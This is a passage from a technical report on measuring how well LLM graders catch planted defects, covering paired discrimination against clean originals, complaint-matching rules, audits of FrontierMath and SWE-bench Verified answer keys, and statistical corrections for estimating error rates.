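Some altered copies turn out to be sound, and filtering for subtle defects can greatly increase their share. Suppose a tester makes 10,000 altered copies, of which 3% are sound, and keeps only those that a critic passes. If the critic catches 95% of real defects and wrongly flags 5% of sound copies, it passes 485 of the 9,700 real defects and 285 of the 300 sound copies. Of the 770 "subtle defects" that remain, 37% are not defects. A better critic makes this share higher, because it passes fewer real defects and more sound copies. A tester who filters this way needs to check validity again afterward, even if very few of the original copies were sound.

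### Answers taken from the faulty work

A check can also be useless because its reference answer comes from the work it judges. Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured this in an air traffic control simulator (an oracle is the part of a test that decides whether a result is right). One test checks the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped loop that waiting aircraft fly. A mutant lowers a speed in the simulator from 230 to 200 knots, which makes the loop 24% narrower. The test allows a deviation of only 6%, but it still passes because it calculates the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function at the same wrong speed, so the expected width shrinks too.

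To repair the test, Canedo first gave it a turn radius that did not come from the simulator's code, and it caught one of the 46 mutants it had been missing. Canedo then also took the speed from the published flight procedure instead of the simulated aircraft, and the test caught eight more. In the opposite experiment, Canedo took a check that had been sound and made it depend on the code under test, and it stopped catching 4 of the 19 mutants in its set. Canedo recorded each prediction before measuring the effect, which makes the explanation more convincing, but all the results come from one system and one author.

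The same thing can easily happen to a known-answer item, as the channel calculation shows. Suppose a solution swaps area and perimeter and gets a radius of 1.157 m. A checking program that takes this radius from the solution and recomputes the discharge gets 15.06 m³/s, which matches the solution, so it approves the error. To catch it, the program has to start from the width and depth given in the problem. A reference answer written by the model under evaluation carries a similar risk, since the model may make the same mistake in both places.

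### Audits of two trusted answer keys

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Models submit their answers as short programs, which leaves little room for dispute over what they answered, so most of the risk lies in the problems and the stored answers. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) corrected 135 problems across the whole benchmark and removed 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

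Some of the corrections may have left the answer unchanged, so the share of wrong answers may be lower than 42%. That figure is still high for a set that received so much expert attention. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours to solve, and some take days, so a thorough second check takes a lot of work. AI reduces that work, but it is least likely to flag mistakes that the models also make.

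SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems, was checked more strictly. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems. Each problem comes from an issue that developers reported and fixed in a public Python project. A model receives the issue description and must write a fix that passes hidden tests, including tests from the developers' own fix.

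OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers re-examined each of 138 problems and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix need not share. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that wasn't in the description. For example, one description covers a single bug, but its tests come from a fix for three. These tests depend on one correct solution and reject others, whereas Canedo's depended on the faulty code and accepted it.

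If a tester used these results as known answers for a code grader, every working fix that fails a flawed test would enter the set as "defective". A grader that correctly approved such a fix would appear to have missed a defect, which is the error that q measures.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI chose, not to all 500. OpenAI chose them because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts, and flawed tests are one reason a capable model might fail. If all the other problems were sound, the flaws would affect 16% of the set. Epoch AI also marks the benchmark as "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, after its own review.

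Checking the grader's failures first is also an efficient way to audit a set of planted defects. If 100 of 1,000 items labelled "defective" are actually sound, a grader with S = 0.95 and F = 0.05 passes 140 items, of which 45 are real defects and 95 are sound. If reviewers recheck only these 140 and remove the sound ones, 905 items remain, of which the grader flagged 860. The measured sensitivity is then 95.0%, almost exactly the true value, for 14% of the work of a full review. The remaining error comes from five sound items that the grader flagged and nobody rechecked. To compare several graders fairly, reviewers have to recheck every item that any grader passed, then score all the graders on the same corrected set.

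## How to tell whether the grader caught the defect

A grader can flag an item with a planted defect without catching the defect. It might have flagged the intact original as well, or objected to something else in the item. If a grader rejects the channel calculation with the swapped radius because the answer has too many decimal places, its verdict matches the label, and a simple count of flags counts this as a catch. Testers guard against this by also giving the grader the intact original of each item, and by comparing the grader's stated reasons with the recorded defect.

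### Comparing each defective copy with its original

*Paired discrimination* is the grader's flag rate on defective items minus its flag rate on their clean parents. Suppose a grader reads ten defective copies and, separately, the ten originals:

| | Original flagged | Original passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy flagged** | 3 pairs | 4 pairs |
| **Copy passed** | 1 pair | 2 pairs |

The grader flagged seven of the ten copies, so its sensitivity is 70%. It also flagged four of the originals, so its paired discrimination is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Only the pairs with differing verdicts affect the result:

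paired discrimination = (b − c) / n

Here b is the number of pairs in which the grader flagged only the copy (4), c is the number in which it flagged only the original (1), and n is the total number of pairs. Subtracting c corrects for chance, because a grader with erratic verdicts will flag only the original about as often as it flags only the copy.

The three pairs in which the grader flagged both the original and the copy add nothing to the score. The grader may have found the defect in some of those copies, but a yes-or-no verdict isn't enough to tell. A grader that flags 40% of the originals therefore can't score above 0.6.

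Paired discrimination must be zero, on average, when the defect changes nothing that the grader sees. Let V be everything the grader sees of an item, and f(V) the probability that it flags an item on seeing V. The expected paired discrimination for one pair is

f(V of the copy) − f(V of the original)

If the two inputs are identical, the difference is zero for any f, so using a more capable grader doesn't change it. Sensitivity can still be anything from 0 to 100%, because f(V) can. This argument doesn't cover a grader that can look things up for itself, for example by querying the shop's database.

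### Sensitivity without detection on the support desk

Mohammadi used this measure on the 300 defective refund runs. The table compares the two graders built on the 14B model, the reply-only grader and the step-checking grader, which received the whole run.

| Defect family (50 runs each) | Reply changed? | Reply-only: sensitivity | Reply-only: paired discrimination | Step-checking: sensitivity | Step-checking: paired discrimination |
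|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order looked up again instead of the policy | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Policy fetched for an invented product | No | 34% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Eligibility check skipped | No | 74% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Unauthorised amount refunded | No | 76% | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Early stop | Yes | 100% | 0.66 | 96% | 0.96 |
| Invented promise in the reply | Yes | 50% | 0.16 | 18% | 0.18 |

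The reply-only grader could not see skipped checks or wrong amounts, even though its sensitivity makes it look fairly good at noticing them. Sensitivity differs among the first four families because the tester planted their defects in different kinds of cases. On clean runs, the grader flagged 13 of 17 replies about full refunds, 10 of 17 about refunds less a restocking fee, 10 of 16 about orders already refunded, and none of the other 50. A tester can skip the eligibility check or refund the wrong amount only where a refund is due, so those two families contain many replies that this grader would flag anyway. When Mohammadi reran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that runs the model, sensitivity on the four families fell to between 20% and 26%, while paired discrimination stayed at zero.

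The last row is just as misleading without pairing. The reply-only grader flagged 50% of the invented promises and the step-checking grader flagged 18%, but after subtracting the flags on the originals, the two are about equal. The 18% also depends on how the promises were worded. The tester used four fixed sentences, and the step-checking grader flagged the one about an apology voucher in 8 of 8 runs and the other three in 1 of 42. With a different mix of sentences, the family's score could have been close to zero or much higher.

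Separating serious defects from minor ones does not solve the problem. The reply-only grader flagged 84% of the defects that led to a wrong outcome, such as a wrong refund, and 45% of those that did not. The 84% overstates how well it finds serious defects, because 55 of its 105 flags on them were on runs whose replies were the same as the originals', where it could not have seen the defect. The paired figures are 0.39 for serious defects and 0.05 for minor ones, and both come entirely from the two defect families that change the reply.

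The 8B grader flags nearly everything and has a paired discrimination of −0.01. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, still looks good at 0.85 because three-quarters of the test runs are defective.

Mohammadi also tested whether the step-checking grader did better because it saw more or because its instructions were different. When the model saw every step but was told to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four families with unchanged replies was 0.69, compared with 1.00 when it was told to check each step. It still flagged every refund that lacked the check or had the wrong amount, but it flagged only 6 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up the order again instead of the policy. The model had to see the steps to detect any of these defects, and it detected all of them only when told to check each step.

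### What the grader needs to see

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, applied Mohammadi's design to agents that work with patient records. The tasks come mostly from MedAgentBench, a benchmark of 300 physician-written tasks on a simulated hospital record system. A run could serve as a clean parent only if it passed both the benchmark's own grader and a stricter rule-based checker. From 193 such runs, Ghafouri made 416 defective copies in eight families. Six open-weight models with 8 to 120 billion parameters then graded them with different amounts of information:

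| What the graders saw | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| Also the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The derivation accounts for the −0.01 but not for the 0.00 beside it, because the defects behind the 0.00 did change the answer. A grader can see a defect without having the evidence needed to recognize it. If an agent reports a wrong laboratory value, for example, the wrong number is in the answer, but a grader without the record has nothing to compare it with.

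With the full record, paired discrimination over all families was 0.75. The agent's reasoning added nothing overall, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Sensitivity, averaged over the six graders, varied greatly by family:

| Defect family | Copies | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Dose or value in the wrong unit | 60 | 99% |
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 95% |
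| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 80% |
| Order placed or omitted against the laboratory result | 60 | 78% |
| Reported value contradicts the record | 60 | 49% |

The 95% for skipped laboratory checks overstates how well the graders recognized the defect. Paired discrimination in that family was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least 21% of the parents, compared with 6% of all clean runs. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped check. The rule-based checker caught all 38 but none of the wrong codes, and combining it with a majority vote of the six graders caught 97% of all the defects. The checker could not raise a false alarm in this test because only parents that passed it were included.

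Ghafouri's study is a single-author preprint that used small open models and one simulated record system, so its percentages are weak evidence about the strongest commercial graders. The effect of missing evidence is probably more general. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found it with commercial models and with errors that nobody had planted. In one of their examples, a user asks what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replies that the passages it retrieved don't include this information, although one of them gives a price range per square foot. A grader given only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it flagged the answer when it was also given the passages.

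Using a more expensive model did not make up for a missing source document. Kumar and colleagues compared three graders, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 human-labeled claims. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and the share of correct items that the grader passes. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The three graders scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

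A false line of context can also make a grader miss a defect it would otherwise catch. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether graders notice that an answer cites an internet standard that a later one has replaced. The graders always saw the title, date and abstract of both standards, which contained the evidence for the defect. In one condition they also saw a line from a register of replacements. For 24 of the defective answers, the researchers had removed the replacement from the register, so the line said that the old standard was still in force. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of these 24 defects without the register line and 1 with it. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. Warning the graders that the register was incomplete restored most of the catches but also caused false alarms on standards that were still in force.

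### Harmless edits and other controls

Pairing corrects for a grader's general tendency to flag, but an edited copy can differ from its original in more than the defect. If the edit also made the writing awkward, as happened with some of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues planted, a grader that reacts only to the awkwardness would still get a high paired discrimination.

A harmless-edit control is a copy the tester changes without making it wrong. In the channel calculation, the tester could write 6.480 m² for 6.48 m², or compute the wetted perimeter before the area, since neither depends on the other. If the grader flags these copies more often than the originals, it is reacting to the editing. Ghafouri included 60 such controls, with reordered fields or an extra zero at the end of a number, and found little change in the graders' discrimination. These edits are mild, though, and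 when a language model rewrites a passage to introduce an error, a fairer control is a passage the same model rewrote without introducing one.

Other controls test for particular shortcuts. A grader could catch every outdated citation by flagging all old standards, so Shah and colleagues also gave the graders the same answers with the question dated before the replacement existed, which makes the citation correct. In a pilot, a 32B open model flagged almost every old citation regardless of the question's date. A grader could also flag any standard that has a newer related document, so Shah and colleagues included standards that a later document had amended but not replaced. Without the register, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of 48 outdated citations and wrongly flagged 8 of 48 amended standards. Every amended standard that any grader flagged had nearly the same title as the newer document, which suggests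 that the graders treat similar titles as evidence of replacement. Some of these flags may be defensible, because a few of the amendments introduce a new version of the protocol.

### Scoring by the stated reason

Many graders return a list of complaints. The tester then needs a matching rule to decide whether any complaint describes the planted defect, and this rule can be wrong too.

Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, automated the matching for class diagrams, which show the concepts in a software system, their attributes and the relationships between them. The grader reads a written description of the system and a diagram, then lists the diagram's faults. The researchers applied 11 mutation operators to 50 diagrams, producing 547 mutants. Five operators follow fixed rules, such as deleting a class or reversing a relationship. The other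 six use a language model to help add something that does not belong, such as a class from an unrelated field. Each operator also writes a short description of the defect, such as "the class Library is missing".

A small model turns this description and each complaint into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The program then measures how similar they are and declares a kill if

highest similarity between the description and any complaint ≥ 0.55

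Six graders (three models, each with two prompts) caught 82.4% of the mutants on average. The rate ranged from 62.3% for a deleted attribute to 97.8% for an added attribute from an unrelated field. Delcourt and colleagues warn that a test set with a large share of such easy mutants can make a grader look better at catching subtle ones than it is.

The matching rule has error rates of its own. On 209 judgments that the researchers labelled by hand, 86% of the kills it declared were real, and it found 95% of the real ones. If both rates held for the whole test, the true share of catches would be

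82.4% × 0.86 / 0.95 ≈ 75%

This correction is rough because all 209 judgments came from one model and the researchers chose the threshold to fit them. When graders rarely catch an operator's defects, a larger share of its declared kills is probably false, so the hardest families may need the largest correction.

A different rule can even change the conclusion. Kumar and colleagues had a grader look for 562 errors that people had marked in 400 answers, with and without the source passages, and matched its complaints to the errors in two ways:

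| Matching rule | Errors found, answer only | Errors found, answer and source |
|---|---|---|
| The complaint quotes text that overlaps the marked error | 95% | 92% |
| A small language model decides whether the complaint identifies the error | 65% | 91% |

Giving graders the source made no clear difference under the overlap rule, but it raised the share of errors found by 26 percentage points under the other rule. A grader that quotes nearly everything can easily satisfy the overlap rule. In a related test, graders without the source marked 73–80% of the text in error-free answers as wrong.

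To check the language-model matcher, Kumar and colleagues paired lists of complaints with errors from different answers, where any match must be false. The matcher accepted 3 of 300 such pairs. A second model agreed with 92–96% of its decisions on the real pairs. On a set of news summaries, however, the share of errors that the second model counted as caught was about 20 points lower, with and without the source. Nobody checked the decisions by hand, and Kumar and colleagues lead with results that need no matcher.

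Another approach is to have the grader choose its reason from a fixed list. Shah and colleagues count a catch only if the grader names the cited standard and gives "replaced" as the reason. This rule hardly changed the count on defective answers. Without the register, Claude Opus 4.5 complained about 38 of 48 and gave the right reason for 37. On correct answers that cite the newer standard, it complained about 19 of 48 but never said that the standard was outdated. Its false-alarm rate was therefore 40% if any complaint blocks an answer, but zero if only a report of an outdated citation does.

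If the answer key is a fixed list, a grader can be marked wrong for finding the defect but naming it differently. Mohammadi's step-checking grader flagged all 50 runs in which the agent fetched the policy for an invented product, but in 35 of them it called the error "wrong tool" instead of "hallucinated argument". Both descriptions are reasonable. Locations cause a similar problem when the defect is a missing step. When an agent stops too early, the answer key gives the last step it took, which was correct, so a grader that names the missing next step is marked wrong. A tester can avoid both problems by listing all acceptable reasons and locations before the test.

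Testers who score a grader by the reason or location it gives still need clean controls. Mohammadi's 8B grader named the exact planted step in 222 of the 300 defective runs, but it also flagged every clean run. A tester who looked only at the defective runs would credit it with catching 74% of the defects.

### How long lists inflate catches

A longer list of complaints gives the matching rule more chances to find a match by accident. If each unrelated complaint has probability p of matching the planted defect, a list of n complaints produces at least one false match with probability

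1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

provided the matches are independent. With p = 5%, this is 10% for two complaints, 30% for seven and 64% for twenty.

In the study of class diagrams, the six graders made 428 complaints in 60 readings of unaltered diagrams, about seven per reading, and experts judged fewer than half of them valid. A grader's kill ratio is a poor guide to how many of its complaints are valid. GPT-5-mini killed 86.6% of the mutants and GPT-5.3-Codex 87.1%, but only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's complaints about unaltered diagrams were valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-Codex's.

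Kumar and colleagues saw the same inflation when they replaced the source passages with ones from a different question. The mismatched passages could not help the grader find errors, but the share of marked errors it found rose from 61% to 76%, and false alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 to 20.9. The grader was flagging more of the text, and some of the extra flags landed on real errors.

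False complaints also do damage when a system acts on them. In another experiment by the same team, a model revised its answers using feedback from a grader that had not seen the instructions, and the share of requirements the answers met fell from 84% to 70%. Asking the model to revise without any feedback instead raised the share to 87%.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) plants 100 errors in ten psychology papers but does not measure false positives, a limitation stated in the paper. With ten errors in each paper, a review system that raises dozens of objections has a good chance of matching several. One protection is to limit the number of complaints, as Xi and colleagues did by allowing ten passages. A more direct one is to run the matching rule on the grader's complaints about the clean parent, using the description of the defect in the copy. The parent does not have this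 defect, so every match is false. Subtracting the rate of these false matches from the match rate for the copy gives a paired discrimination for complaints. The kill ratio of Delcourt and colleagues does not subtract false matches.

Across the six graders, the kill ratio had a correlation of 0.62 with the share of complaints that experts judged valid, and the two measures ranked 11 of the 15 pairs of graders the same way. This is some evidence that planted defects can help a developer choose between prompts or models, although with only six graders a correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

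As with the *Counsel* dataset, the experts reviewed only what the graders had flagged, so the count left out errors that no grader mentioned. The result therefore doesn't show that the graders catch natural errors at a similar rate. Testing sensitivity to natural errors would require diagrams in which experts had first marked all the errors themselves. That is hard to do well, since the experts in this study gave the same initial label to only 65% of the complaints.

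### Errors that the grader mentions and then passes

A grader can also describe the defect and still approve the item. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts on defective runs and found nine that described the contradiction between the reported value and the patient's record.

*ProReviewer* (2026) describes a similar loss in a system that writes peer reviews. The test used 115 papers, each with one planted error, and counted a detection only if the final review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. The system detected 27% of the errors, the best result in the comparison. In some of the failures, it had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

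Sometimes the required reply format gives the grader no way to report what it has found. Shah and colleagues later added a reason to their list for cases where the register conflicts with the evidence. Gemini chose it for 14 of the 24 citations whose replacements were missing from the register, although it had passed nearly all of them without comment before. The other three graders seldom or never used it.

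Whether these cases count as catches depends on how people will use the grader. If its verdict decides whether an order goes through, it is a miss when the grader mentions a contradiction in its explanation but still approves the order. A developer may be able to fix this kind of miss by changing the instructions or the reply format, whereas an ordinary miss may require a more capable model.

### What to report

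A report on such a test should give the results for each defect family separately, and for each wording if a family uses only a few. For every family, it should state the four counts from the table of pairs, so that readers can work out sensitivity, the false-alarm rate on the parents and paired discrimination. Alongside these, it should give the results on harmless edits and explain how unreadable replies were treated, since that can change the score. Shah and colleagues count unreadable replies against the grader on both defective and correct items, while Mohammadi's software would have counted them as passes, though none occurred.

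The report should also include exactly what the grader saw, its instructions and the software version that ran it, and mark each defect that left the grader's input unchanged. A low score on those defects is a reason to show the grader more, but it doesn't measure the model's ability.

If the test uses a matching rule, readers need the rule, the maximum number of complaints and the rule's error rates. The tester can estimate the error rates by checking a sample of matches and non-matches by hand, ideally for each grader separately, since a rule tuned on one model's phrasing may miss another's.

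## From catches to an estimate of sensitivity

Mills's estimate of the number of natural errors in a program is

total natural errors ≈ natural errors found × errors planted / planted errors found

Suppose a tester plants 100 errors in a program, and a debugger finds 80 of them along with 40 natural ones. The estimate is 40 × 100 / 80 = 50 natural errors, so 10 are left. This estimate is right only if the debugger finds natural errors at the same rate as planted ones, an assumption called equal catchability. If the debugger finds only half of the natural errors, the program had 80 of them and 40 are left. The counts are the same in both cases, so the tester cannot tell from them which one is true.

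Chance also affects the estimate, especially when few errors are planted. In an example from *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a program has 80 bugs of its own and 20 planted ones, and a debugger finds 25. The formula gives exactly 80 if 5 of the 25 are planted, 63 if 6 are, and 105 if 4 are. *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (Duran and Wiorkowski, 1981) shows how to calculate correct confidence limits for such estimates. For the program with 100 planted errors, a rough calculation puts the number left between 3 and 20, and that range still depends on the errors being equally easy to catch.

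Isoda (1995), in *A criticism on the capture-and-recapture method for software reliability assurance*, complained that most of the literature gave only the point estimate, although a decision to stop testing requires confidence that few bugs remain. Isoda also argued that the method fails altogether in the final phase of testing, because it is very hard to make enough planted bugs equivalent to those still in the program. By then, debuggers have removed the easy bugs, so the planted ones would have to be as hard to find as the ones everyone has missed.

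Lloyd, Yip and Chan (1999), in *Estimating the Number of Faults*, point out that a tester can correct for unequal catchability if the ratio between the two rates is known and constant. In the first example, natural errors are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as easy to find as planted ones, and dividing the estimate of 50 by 0.625 gives the correct 80. But to learn the ratio, the tester needs a set of natural errors already found by other means. Lloyd and colleagues also calculate that planting helps most early in a search. If every detection takes the same effort, then once debuggers have found and removed about two-thirds of the faults, the gain in accuracy is no longer worth the effort of finding the planted faults as well.

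There is some evidence on how planted and natural errors compare in difficulty. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* describes 408 versions of 17 Pascal programs, each version with one planted error. Both the planted errors and the programs' own errors varied widely in difficulty, but their average difficulty could still have differed. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same grader of clinical notes scored 0.939 on errors that the researchers constructed and 0.827 on errors that physicians curated.

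### How many items a test needs

For a grader, testers usually want the catch rate itself, the 80 out of 100. If the items are independent, the number of catches follows a binomial distribution, and a 95% interval for the sensitivity S measured on n items is roughly

S ± 1.96 × √(S(1 − S)/n)

This formula fails for small samples and for rates close to 0 or 100%. For 9 catches out of 10, it gives 71% to 109%. Wilson's interval, a common alternative, avoids impossible values:

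| Catches | Measured sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 27 of 30 | 90% | 74% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 270 of 300 | 90% | 86% to 93% |

A test of 300 defects in six families has 50 per family, so its estimate for each family is much less certain than its overall estimate. Mohammadi's step-checking grader caught 48 of 50 early stops, which is consistent with a sensitivity from 87% to 99%.

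If a grader misses nothing, the tester can use the *rule of three*. A grader with miss rate m gets through n independent items without a miss with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives about 3/n. No misses in 300 items therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most about 1%. (A two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at each end and so reaches a little higher. That is why zero false alarms in 100 runs allowed a rate of up to 3.6% and not 3%.)

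Resampling can hide this uncertainty. Ghafouri used it to calculate intervals, drawing thousands of new samples from the test's own results and measuring how much the figure varied. Five of the six graders missed none of the 12 errors with the highest potential for harm, so every new sample also contained no misses, and the reported interval for their miss rate is 0 to 0. Under the exact form of the rule of three, 12 catches out of 12 are compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%. The sixth grader, the medically trained MedGemma 27B, missed four of the 12, and its interval runs from 8% to 67%.

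### Items that share a parent or a rule

The formulas for independent items usually make a planted test look more precise than it is. If a grader misunderstands one clean parent, it may fail on all the copies made from it. A common approximation for the number of independent items that a test is worth is

effective number = n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of items in each group, such as the copies of one parent, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. If 300 items come from 30 parents, with ten copies each and ρ = 0.3, they are worth 300/3.7 = 81 independent items. A grader that misses none of them could still have a miss rate of up to 3.7%, compared with 1% if all 300 were independent. If the grader always catches or misses all ten copies together, the items are worth only 30, and the bound is about 10%. The tester can't estimate ρ from a grader that misses nothing,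 and so has to assume a value.

Sharing a mutation operator can matter even more. The step-checking grader on Mohammadi's support desk caught 9 of 50 invented promises. The 50 runs used only four wordings, and the grader reliably caught only one of them. Counting this as one catch out of four gives an interval of 5% to 70%, whereas treating the 50 runs as independent gives 10% to 31%. Another 500 runs with the same four wordings would barely narrow the wider interval.

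Repeating an item adds little for the same reason. When Ghafouri had the graders judge a tenth of the items again, 93.4% of the verdicts stayed the same. Using several graders doesn't provide independent evidence either, because their errors largely overlap. Combining all six graders raised paired discrimination to only 0.85, from 0.81 for the best single grader.

The usual remedy is to resample whole groups. Ghafouri resampled the 162 tasks rather than the 416 defects, keeping all runs of a task together. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to judge whether pairs drawn from different reviews were similar. Its 65,704 pairs came from only 82 papers, so it resampled papers. Resampling by task or paper accounts for items that share a task or paper, but it doesn't correct for having few defect families, since every new sample contains the same ones.

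### A family that nobody planted

When a tester has eight families of items, each added item gives a more precise estimate of how well the grader does on those eight. But for estimating how well it would do on a ninth family, the sample size is eight, however many items each family has.

Ghafouri's results show how far apart the answers can be. The graders' average sensitivity ranged from 49% to 99% across the eight families and was 84% over all the defects. For a single grader with that rate on 416 independent items, the interval would be about 80% to 88%. Ghafouri does not estimate the rate for an untested family, but a crude calculation from the published figures is easy. The eight rates have a mean of 86% and a standard deviation of 17 percentage points. If the ninth rate comes from the same normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for it is

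86 ± 2.36 × 17 × √(1 + 1/8) ≈ 86 ± 42

The multiplier 2.36 comes from the t-distribution for eight observations, and the 1/8 allows for uncertainty about the mean. The upper end works out to 128%, but a catch rate can't exceed 100%, so the interval is 44% to 100%. On these figures, the grader might catch everything in a new family or miss more than half of it.

A sensitivity of 128% is a sign that the normal distribution is the wrong model. A logit model would be better because it works with the logarithm of S/(1 − S), which keeps the result between 0 and 100%. A full version would also account for family sizes, which range from 18 to 60. Simply repeating the calculation on the logit scale gives an interval of 21% to 99.8%. Eight numbers are too few to show which interval's lower end is closer to the truth.

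Both intervals treat the new family as a random draw from the same population as the others. That is doubtful, because testers choose families that they think of and can easily produce, and the families they leave out may be harder for a grader for the same reasons. One of the families Ghafouri planted, reported values that contradict the record, had a sensitivity of 49%. Applied to only the other seven families, the crude method predicts 69% to 100% for a new family, and 49% is far below that interval.

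### Correcting the error rate of real work

When a developer runs a grader on ordinary work, the share of items that it flags is not the share that is faulty. Some flags are false alarms, and some errors get no flag. If e is the share of items with an error, S the grader's sensitivity and F its false-alarm rate, then

share flagged = eS + (1 − e)F

The effect of mislabelled items on measured sensitivity followed the same pattern. Solving for e gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening:

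e = (share flagged − F) / (S − F)

If a grader raises no false alarms, this is Mills's estimator, which divides the number of errors found by the share of errors that the grader finds. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same correction for language-model graders.

Suppose a grader flags 6% of a system's outputs and its false-positive rate, F, is 3%. If its sensitivity, S, is 0.90, the corrected error rate is 0.03/0.87 = 3.4%. If S is 0.50, it is 0.03/0.47 = 6.4%. So if the grader catches 90% of planted errors but only half of natural ones, a developer who used the sensitivity measured on planted errors would estimate the error rate at little more than half its true value.

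When errors are rare, however, a mistake in F changes the result far more than an equal mistake in S. At an error rate of 3.4%, a mistake of one percentage point in F changes the result by 1.1 points, while the same mistake in S changes it by 0.04. S distorts the result so much in the example because it is wrong by 40 points. Sensitivity to planted and natural errors could plausibly differ by that much, whereas testers can usually measure F on ordinary correct work.

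Work on corrections of this kind for language-model graders has expanded quickly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the correction with a confidence interval that also covers uncertainty about the grader's own rates. They call a *correct* answer positive, so sensitivity in their paper means the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. Rewritten for errors, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

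[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − e)² F(1 − F)/m₀ + e² S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S − F)²

Here a is the share flagged, n is the number of outputs the grader judged, m₀ is the number of known-correct items used to test the grader, and m₁ is the number of known-defective ones.

With 10,000 outputs, 300 correct items, 300 defective ones and S = 0.90, the interval around the example's error rate of 3.4% is 1.2% to 5.7%. The correct items account for 94% of the variance and the defective ones for less than half a percent. Increasing the correct items to 3,000 narrows the interval to between 2.6% and 4.3%, while adding defective ones would make almost no difference. In Lee and colleagues' procedure for choosing the mix, the tester first labels about ten items of each kind, then uses the results to decide how many more of each to collect.

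Neither interval includes 6.4%, the true rate if the grader catches only half of the natural errors. The formula accounts for chance in drawing the test items, but it still assumes that S is the same for planted and natural errors. Lee and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased when the test set and the real work differ. Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that this result holds if the grader's verdicts depend only on whether an answer is correct. The estimate can therefore stay unbiased when 75% of test items are defective and only 3% of real work is, but not when the test set's defects are easier to spot.

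Fiedler shows what can happen when the condition fails. Two models answered biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and Gemma 3 was in fact 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers. The divisor in the correction, S − F, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and a small divisor magnifies any mistake in the rates. Fiedler compared several ways to estimate Gemma's lead:

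| Method | Estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared set of grader rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the raw result worse, and its interval still clearly favoured the wrong model. Separate rates avoided that, but the interval was too wide to use. PPI++ starts with an estimate from human labels on a sample of each model's answers and uses the grader's verdicts only to refine it, giving them less weight the less informative they are. Here it identified the better model but overstated its lead.

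A set of planted defects is also a shared set, and in one respect a more extreme case, because none of the evaluated systems made the errors in it. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's rates on each model's answers, with intervals, before trusting any correction. If S − F is small or differs between the models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim instead of picking the method that gives the best-looking estimate.

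### How much a flag is worth

A grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on how common errors are. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the strongest grader's flags would point to real errors. If 5% were faulty, 63% would. About two-thirds of the runs in the test were faulty, so precision measured directly on them would be a poor guide to the grader's precision in use.

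The same calculation for a grader with a false-alarm rate of 3% shows what a wrong sensitivity does:

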